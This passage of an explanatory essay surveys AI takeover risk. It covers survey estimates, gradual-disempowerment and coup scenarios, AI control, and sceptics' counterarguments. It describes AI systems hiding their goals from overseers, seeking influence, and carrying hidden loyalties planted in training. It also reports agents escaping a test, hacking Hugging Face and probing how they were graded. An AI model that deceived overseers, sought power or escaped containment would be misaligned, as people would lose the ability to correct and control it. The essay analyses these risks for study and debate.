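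The result depends on the choice of layers. If the moderate optimist added a fifth way to survive and gave it a 50 per cent chance of working, the risk would fall by half. But a single cause could defeat two layers. An AI that hides its goals well enough to get through alignment training may also be good at hiding them from its overseers. If the moderate optimist therefore cut the chance of oversight working from 50 to 20 per cent, the risk would rise to 10 per cent.

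Asking about survival shifts the burden of proof onto optimists, but the arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's. His numbers imply a 48 per cent chance that people lack the means or a strong incentive to build APS systems. If they have both, there is a 60 per cent chance that safe systems would not be much harder to build than unsafe ones. If safe systems are much harder to build, there is a 74 per cent chance that people would avoid or contain the damage. The chance that none of these three things happens is about 5 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues, however, consider the next few thousand years rather than the period to 2070. They also count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive, but not an AI government that leaves people free in their private lives. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable with his.

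Their approach has the awkward consequence that preventing accidents may make a ban less likely. Suppose that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is hurt, so nobody demands a ban, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since most accidents would have little effect on the chance of a ban. But they suggest that anyone who relies on a ban should plan to make use of the accidents that occur.

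### What researchers and forecasters say

AI Impacts published the newest large survey of AI researchers in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. Their median estimate of the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 per cent. The mean was 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave much higher answers. About a quarter put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

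*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a median of 5 per cent from a survey of 2,778 researchers a year earlier. Opinion may have changed much less than the doubling of the median suggests. IFLScience quotes the 2023 finding that between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the risk above 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. In the 2024 survey, 51 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. When many people answer either 5 or 10 per cent, the median can double even if only a few of them change their answers.

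Respondents were not necessarily preoccupied with takeover. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Thirty-four per cent said faster progress would make them more optimistic, and the same share said slower progress would.

Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made the method seem less robust than it is. But no method could remove the main difficulties. Nine in ten people invited did not reply, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.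 Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task 56 years before they expected every occupation to be automatable, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

Forecasters have more practice at estimating probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which over 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical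 tasks by 2030. The institute's summary does not give sample sizes.

That 10 per cent matches AI Impacts' median, but the two numbers describe different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition includes a pandemic that kills a billion people but leaves the survivors in charge. AI Impacts' definition excludes that pandemic but includes a bloodless takeover, which the Forecasting Research Institute's does not. The threshold for harm can matter even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round study of 272 experts in which "catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The experts estimated that, without special efforts to reduce the risks, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of being catastrophic within five years.

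A median can also hide wide disagreement. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on whether AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number.

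Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions and checking which came true. Nobody can do that with human extinction, and a good record on elections or AI benchmarks may not carry over to an event with no precedent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. In the same interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." The surveys are good evidence that concern about catastrophe extends well beyond a few activists, but we can't use them to determine whether the probability is 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

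## The case that humans could lose control without an AI revolt

People might lose control even if AI systems don't seek power and do more or less what their owners ask. Companies and governments could hand over so much work to AI that they no longer need people, and then gradually stop serving them. Or a few people could use obedient AI to seize power from everyone else. Such a coup isn't strictly an AI takeover, since people would be in charge, but nearly all of humanity would still have lost control.

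### Christiano's whimper and bang

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early account of gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He described two kinds of failure, a "whimper" and a "bang", which could happen in the same world. He thought failure probably wouldn't look like a malicious AI taking its makers by surprise.

The whimper happens because some goals are easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because there is no simple measure of whether he decided well. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to help much more with persuading Bob than with helping him decide. Similarly, a police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might start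 by preventing crime, and later find that it is easier to suppress complaints.

People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. Christiano thinks this would work for a while, until the system became too complicated for people to check. AI would then do the checking, and its trainers would have to reward it for something measurable too. An investor might own shares in very profitable companies and spend the profits on improving the world, while AI advisers manipulated her into thinking that the spending was working. Countries that slowed down would fall behind the others. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

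In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano explained why people who had delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI workers might be unable to take it back. They would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI workers would be powerful enough to stop them.

The bang involves AI systems that seek influence, but no single system leads a revolt. Training keeps the systems that perform well, and performing well is a good way for an influence-seeking system to gain more influence. Such systems might run much of the economy and behave well until a war or cyberattack made many of them fail at once, leaving people unable to restore order. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order, find that the automated army ignores it, and discover that their emergency response depends on the same machines.

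"Gradual" can be misleading here. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained in the comments that readers were concluding that no robot army ever seizes control. Christiano agreed that robot armies are an important part of the "bang" and conceded that the "whimper" might be short, with perhaps about a year between things going wrong and a robot takeover. He was describing the last period in which people could still have changed the outcome, and an onlooker might barely notice it.

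Christiano also said that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he thought the most realistic failures were near misses. In a near miss, AI could steer society badly in ways that nobody could measure. It wouldn't kill people or tamper with the cameras, at least for a long time, because a weaker AI could catch it preparing to. Shulman answered that this halfway state is unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo most of the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

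The whimper scenario therefore requires AI that is good enough to prevent obvious disasters but not good enough to help people understand subtle ones. This is possible, since it is much easier to check whether anyone is dying than whether society is going well, but only a fairly narrow range of AI abilities would meet both conditions.

### Losing the need for people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that applies even if every AI does what its owner wants. Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people. A government that starves its workers has no one to tax, and a company that drives away its staff can't make anything to sell. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason is easy to overlook because nobody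 has ever seen a society whose institutions didn't need people.

The economy and the people in it depend on each other. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. People can buy coffee because farmers and baristas want to be paid, and coffee drinkers have money to spend because someone wants their work. If AI did the work more cheaply, by default the money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

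No company has to intend this. An accountant takes years to train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computers. Firms that insist on human oversight would lose customers to faster firms that don't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, leaving employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate. Rising wages would not show that workers were safe. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while people are still needed for the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

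Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Relatively disempowered people may be richer than ever, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to get food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in that path, by meeting people's needs. Absolute disempowerment therefore also requires the state to fail, since a government could tax a booming AI economy and feed everyone.

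Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful it could become. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what was published, an idea could spread without being good for anyone. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and those posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. But the harm was small and AI companies now usually train this behaviour out, so Sydney is also an example of people noticing a problem and fixing it.

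The argument about the state is probably the most important. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, police officers and officials. This has given rulers a reason to educate their people and sometimes to let them vote. It also means people can refuse orders, go on strike or revolt. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI to police the streets would have much less to fear from its citizens. It might still hold elections, but the politicians who won them could depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing laws meant.

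Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which live on oil money or similar income instead of taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison is useful but inconclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Democracies also look after pensioners, who mostly don't work or fight but do vote. But Norway still relies on human police officers, and people still pay for the pensions, so neither example shows what happens when a government needs almost nobody. No country has yet been in that position.

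### How each loss speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to repair a broken economy only shifts the burden to the state. If AI took most jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would be fed, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Giving citizens more direct power over the state would make it more vulnerable to whatever shaped their opinions, which by then might be AI.

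The losses can also make one another worse. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI and makes larger profits. It spends some of that money on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that makes AI workers seem normal, much as tobacco companies once used their money to influence politicians and the public. Looser rules let it replace more people. Wage taxes then bring in less, so the government relies more on the company's taxes and becomes more reluctant to upset it.

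Some people think this is very likely to end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI and then die out through pollution, resource depletion or war. Critch expected most of this risk to fall between 2030 and 2040. Kulveit and colleagues conclude more cautiously that extinction is plausible and that nobody has a concrete plan for preventing the gradual loss of control.

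### Whether people would let it happen

Owning the AI might not keep people in power, although the owners should get rich if their machines do all the work. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners might also be unable to follow what their AI was doing with their property. But many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so their history is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. People who own nothing would also have less reason to expect a share of the wealth.

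People could also vote to stop the process. They would still have real power in the early stages, when their labour mattered. But a country that restricted AI might fall behind one that didn't, so voters in several powerful countries would have to agree. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mainly stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

Aligned AI might warn people in time, but competition can continue even after everyone understands the problem. A bank could believe its AI's warning that banks are making people irrelevant, yet still lose its customers if it alone went back to human staff. To avoid this, the banks would need an agreement. AI might help negotiate one, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest building AI delegates to represent ordinary people's interests. Aligned AI is a better answer to gradual disempowerment than they sometimes imply, but it works only if people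 use it to cooperate as well as to compete.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out people fighting back. In his view, they include the feedback that makes things worse but not the feedback that would slow the process. People also act on their expectations. A solvent bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could likewise cause strikes, bans or unrest before AI could replace most workers. He calls such a break in society a "social singularity".

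Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but their argument that resisters lose out is strongest for one company or country acting alone and much weaker for a majority acting together. Jedlička makes a smooth loss of control look less likely but doesn't show that the people who fight back would win. A violent conflict over AI might even push governments to automate their armies sooner.

### Coups that need few people

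Governments would also be a danger if someone used AI to seize control of them. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could do this. Coups have always needed accomplices. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but the attempt collapsed within three days, partly because commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament. Robot soldiers would not refuse such an order unless someone had designed them to. The report identifies three ways AI could make a coup easier.

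A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally. Each replacement might be legal and even save money. He could then give an unlawful order directly to machines that would carry it out, without going through hundreds of people who could each refuse it or tell a journalist.

An employee of an AI company, or a foreign spy, could give a system a hidden loyalty by training it to behave normally until it had a chance to help them take power. If the army bought that system, it would be acquiring a force loyal to the plotter. A system that helped to train its successors might pass the loyalty on to them. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that a person chose the secret goal.

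The leaders of an AI company could keep exclusive access to their strongest system and run many thousands of copies of it as strategists, hackers and weapons designers. If outsiders had only weaker systems, they might not know what the company could do until it acted.

One reply is that well-designed AI would refuse. Developers could train it to obey the law rather than whoever gives the orders, and to report any plot it found. That would make the president's plan much harder, but it would not protect against the people who control the training, who could quietly remove the rule. To prevent that, outsiders would need to be able to inspect how a company trains its AI and who gets to use it. An AI inspector could help if it did not have the same hidden loyalty.

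Rivals might also stop a coup. If five companies and several governments had AI of similar strength, a plotter in one of them would face strong opposition from the rest. This check fails if one company is far ahead, or if the courts, the army and the police all rent their AI from the same supplier. A coup would be most dangerous in the country with the best AI, because whoever seized power there might be able to dominate the world instead of ruling only one country.

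The two kinds of takeover can overlap. A commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who attempts such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotter has to trust AI with the fighting and can't easily have people supervise it. This risk might deter an ambitious general, but only if he understood it.

### Comparing the scenarios

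In Critch's "production web" scenario, automated companies trade mostly with one another and use up resources that people need to live. His "flash economy" is a faster version, in which several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth between them. In a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, many AI systems spread through the economy until one buys enough computers to pull ahead of the others.

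| Scenario | Speed | Number of AI systems | Who holds power at the end | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | Very fast | One | That AI | Little, if it hides its aims |
| Flash economy | Months to a few years | Several | The AI systems, each with its own territory | Little, since the first year looks like a boom |
| One AI pulls ahead | Gradual, then fast | Many, then one | The winning AI | Visible growth of the leader |
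| Christiano's whimper | Gradual | Many | AI systems pursuing measurable targets | Many small problems but no clear turning point |
| Production web | Gradual | Many | Automated companies | Accidents and growing shortages |
| Christiano's bang | Gradual, then sudden | Many | Influence-seeking AI systems | Some failures, unless quick fixes hide the pattern |
| Gradual disempowerment | Gradual | Many | AI-run institutions that nobody steers | Falling share of income and decisions for people |
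| AI-enabled coup | Slow preparation, quick seizure | One or many | A few people | Little, unless outsiders inspect the AI |

In the whimper, years of warning may not make people safer, because they can see the problems without agreeing on what they mean. But a single failed coup might alarm a government into acting within weeks. The scenarios also call for different precautions. Making AI do what its owner intends directly defends against the bang, but it does little about gradual disempowerment and may make a coup easier.

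Researchers have disagreed about which of these dangers is most likely. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) reported an August 2020 survey of 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. On average, respondents gave 16 per cent to a single superintelligence, 18 per cent to Christiano's whimper and 16 per cent to his bang. They gave 26 per cent to war and deliberate misuse together, and the rest to other scenarios.

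These figures are conditional on AI causing an existential catastrophe. Someone who thought such a catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of happening, and agreed with the average, would put the risk from the whimper at just under 2 per cent.

Respondents also disagreed strongly, which the averages don't show. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, while Clarke and colleagues found that 77 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 per cent or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The clearest trend was that 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for the single superintelligence since they entered the field, though some may have come to expect another disaster first. As Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out, the survey covered people who work on AI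 safety and governance, not AI experts in general. They also answered more than four years before *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI-enabled coups* came out, so the survey can't show how many would now rank either danger above the scenarios they were given.

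## The case that advanced AI will remain controllable

Many people expect AI to change the world without taking it over. Some argue that what an AI can do depends less on its intelligence than on what people let it do. Others see gaps in the argument that AI will take over, or doubt that today's methods can produce an AI as intelligent as a person.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, not that it is unimportant. They also count electricity and the internet as normal. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

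Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), divide intelligence into capability, which is roughly how well a system performs tasks, and power, which is roughly how much it can change the world. For example, a brilliant tax adviser without access to your bank account can't move your money. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can decide how much power to give AI, whereas stories of takeover often treat more capability as more power. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

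But some capabilities are ways of getting power. An adviser who can guess the password to an account doesn't need permission to use it, which is why Carlsmith's argument is about systems that excel at skills such as persuasion and military strategy. People might also hand over power because it saves money, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The distinction between capability and power shows that a capable system must still gain power to take over, but not that people will prevent it from doing so.

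### Why AI might spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades. Someone has to invent a method, such as the large language model, and someone else has to turn it into a useful product. People then have to learn to use the product, and organisations have to adapt their rules and habits to it. There is a limit to how fast each stage can go. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

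Narayanan and Kapoor also point to how little people used the AI they already had. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to only 12 per cent in 2024. These figures are now old, and the first is less reassuring because Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so one product change removed much of the barrier to using them.

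*AI 2027* presents the main opposing view to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. Published two weeks before their essay, it describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, disputes six of their claims in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. In the scenario, AI only has to spread through the company that makes it, not through hospitals or airports. The company's staff are keen to use it, and few outside rules apply there.

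Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an AI that could improve its own design would still need real-world data, customers and permission to become much more useful. They admit, though, that if AI does learn to improve itself, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong.

### The limits of intelligence

In chess, computers can beat any human because they can calculate so much more. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. Some of what decides an election is unpredictable, and they think good forecasters are already close to the limit. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

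Alexander replied that evolution never selected our ancestors for accurate forecasts, so it would be odd if humans had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor object that human ability, in their sense, includes training and tools, so it has risen enormously since prehistoric times and will rise further as people use AI. That is a fair answer, but it could make the prediction impossible to refute. If the human team may use an AI as good as its opponent, the opponent can hardly win by much. The prediction can be properly tested only if the team's tools are simple, as Narayanan and Kapoor originally specified.

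An AI might also be dangerous without being good at forecasting elections. For instance, it could be far better than people at finding software flaws but no better at politics.

### Control without alignment

Banks limit what each cashier can withdraw, require a second signature for large sums and check the records, so they don't have to rely on every cashier being honest. "AI control" applies the same idea to AI. It restricts and monitors a system from outside in case it behaves badly, whereas alignment changes the system itself so that it behaves well. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

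A year later they were less confident. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), published after hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, describes control as "not a solved problem". They still think known methods would have prevented the incident. They are cautiously optimistic about the future, but only if companies invest enough for control to keep up with AI's abilities.

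They say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing AI, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how uneven AI's abilities would be, and therefore how quickly it could improve at hacking.

The mistake about testing matters more than they suggest. Their guide says that AI's risks arise in deployment, not development, so they worry less about the speed of development. But the Hugging Face attack happened before deployment. They have also gone from predicting that companies would control AI to recommending several steps that companies could take to control it but have so far neglected.

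Narayanan and Kapoor also think they were right that misbehaviour would become obvious before it became very harmful. The agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. This is good evidence that some warning comes early. It is weaker evidence about AI that hides its misbehaviour well, because nobody would have caught it.

### Resilience instead of restriction

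Slow adoption doesn't protect against terrorists, who can use a new AI without waiting for hospitals or ministries to reorganise. The journalist Derek Thompson therefore accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view on jobs but not on safety. He thought governments might need extraordinary powers to keep dangerous AI off the market.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience (making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm) over non-proliferation (keeping dangerous AI in few hands). Non-proliferation has partly worked for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep them behind, a government would have to license models and perhaps control what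 researchers publish. If a cheaper training method then let developers get around the restrictions, a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

Resilience would include screening orders for synthetic biology products and helping hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their software. One precedent is the programs that find software flaws much faster than people can. These programs have been freely available for years and became standard tools for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

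Software is a favourable example for resilience because a company can fix a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers, whereas human bodies are harder to repair. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that delaying a dangerous release by a few months can give defenders time to prepare, and that the American government has been bad at the patient work that resilience requires. So the best argument for resilience may be that restrictions will eventually fail, which is also a reason to have both resilience and restrictions.

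### Grace's gaps in the argument

Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, thinks the risk from AI is a reasonable concern but doesn't see why anyone would consider catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists places where the argument that AI poses an existential risk might fail. Most are questions of degree whose answers the argument assumes.

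Whether advanced AI remains controllable may depend partly on how strongly it pursues its goals. A perfect maximiser would try to control anything that could affect its goal, but real systems may only tend towards a goal. Grace imagines a robot built from a huge number of rules like "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy without ever looking for new ways to do so or trying to improve itself. Businesses might prefer AI like this, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company in unexpected ways.

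However, businesses also want AI that can plan, because otherwise they have to pay a person to do it. Grace wrote in August 2022, when she could point to systems that simply turned a prompt into text or a picture. She suggested that if she was right, most demand would continue to be for systems like those. Companies have since put enormous effort into agents. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how they were being graded, which is very different from tidying by rote, though it doesn't show that they had any goal beyond the test.

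Grace also asks how close an AI's values must be to ours. Human values vary from person to person, and being governed by an AI within that range might be no worse for you than being governed by a stranger. Yudkowsky had earlier worried about an AI that lacked one important human value. Without a dislike of boredom, for example, it might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that people leave things out when they write a list from memory, but AI learns from examples, and an AI trained on photographs of faces almost never forgets to draw the nose.

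The example of faces shows that AI can learn a human concept accurately, but an AI could understand our values without sharing them. Grace accepts that if training produced an AI that only pretended to have the intended goal, its real goal could be almost anything. Bensinger's point about new options also still applies, since values that are close enough to ours in familiar situations might have terrible results in unfamiliar ones.

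She argues that power depends on other people's discoveries and cooperation as well as on intelligence. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. An AI a little cleverer than any person would therefore not be a match for a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help.

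But a company can run many copies of an AI, and Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at coordinating and at using humanity's accumulated knowledge. She concludes that the total amount of AI thinking matters. AI systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations.

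Even an AI that could take over might not find it worthwhile. Grace notes that ruling the universe would help her find romance, but it would require far too much effort to consider. A superintelligence would need less effort, though nobody knows how much less.

Grace ends with corporations. They pursue goals that differ from ours, seek power and do things no individual could, so the argument for AI catastrophe seems to imply that they should have destroyed the world too. The obvious reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders. Grace says that if this is what keeps us safe, it needs to be part of the argument about AI. In that case, corporations will become a less comforting example as AI replaces their staff.

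### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks companies are taking the wrong route to human-level intelligence. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models are not a viable path to it, as reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He favours "world models", which learn how a situation is likely to develop rather than which word comes next.

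IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese report from 30 November, sets out Yann LeCun's argument that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. By his calculation, a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly words), or 60 to 90 terabytes at three bytes each, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in as much data by sight alone as the model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet.

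The amount of data is a poor measure of what anyone can learn from it. Most of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, and people born blind become just as intelligent without visual data. Companies also train AI on images and let it practise tasks, so a limit on learning from text need not limit their systems. Even if LeCun is right that such systems lack a feel for the physical world, they might still be good enough at hacking or persuasion to be dangerous.

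LeCun's argument also concerns when human-level AI will arrive more than whether people could control it. If world models are the right route, the question of takeover will return when somebody builds good ones, and LeCun is trying to build them. He told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the 2026 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed badly designed containment and called the incidents entirely preventable. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the precautions were inadequate, but unlike LeCun they think control will need more work as AI improves.

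Alexandr Wang, the AI chief at Meta, where LeCun used to be chief AI scientist, takes the opposite view. In November 2026 he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Both men run organisations with a stake in the answer.

### Common ground and testable predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with their opponents more than the titles of their papers suggest. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Much of it concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, including learning and adapting, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also agree that if it arrived within a decade, it would not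 be a normal technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. Their three co-authors gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

They all consider alignment unsolved and think people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned. They would not let current AI control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions, and they think a secret burst of AI self-improvement could be catastrophic. They disagree about whether control can work without alignment once AI is much cleverer than the people controlling it. *AI 2027* predicts that control would fail in that case.

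The sceptics have made several predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

| Prediction | Made by | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting world events | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI repeatedly beating such teams by a wide margin on the same questions |
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | Narayanan and Kapoor | Controlled trials in which AI does so |
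| Nobody will develop and deploy strong AGI by about 2035 | Narayanan and Kapoor | Its arrival |
| People will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI doing nearly every job better |
| Text alone will never produce human-level AI | LeCun | A system trained only on text that matches people |

LeCun's prediction is hard to test because companies have little reason to train their best systems only on text. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* reports a more immediate test from Narayanan, who said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over, but the wording is vague enough that people could easily disagree about whether any assistant has passed the test.

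Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's AI, Claude. Common Dreams reported that nobody had verified it. A correct proof would make the prediction seem much less likely to hold, though it would not refute it, because a mathematician took part.

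Test scores will not settle the dispute, because both sides think AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a technical breakthrough should not change anyone's mind about their thesis, because the thesis is about AI's effects on society. The most useful evidence would therefore come from what happens after a breakthrough, such as whether AI research speeds up sharply once AI does most of it, and whether companies can still stop their systems from doing what the companies have forbidden.

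## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Societies have a long record of adapting to new technology, which people who expect humans to keep AI under control can cite as evidence. Bostrom thinks much of this record is due to luck. His vulnerable world hypothesis covers all technology, and AI is only one way it might come true.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and the rest are shades of grey, meaning somewhat harmful or mixed in their effects. Nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things. "Our strategy is to hope that there is no black ball," he writes.

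The nearest precedents are European ships and weapons, which were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, although those peoples had not invented them.

In the simplest version of the metaphor, nobody can predict a ball's colour before drawing it. Researchers often have some idea of what they might find, so Bostrom suggests imagining that a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour. He also imagines a crowd of prospectors reaching in at once, and elastic bands between some of the balls, because one discovery can lead to others.

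### Easy nukes

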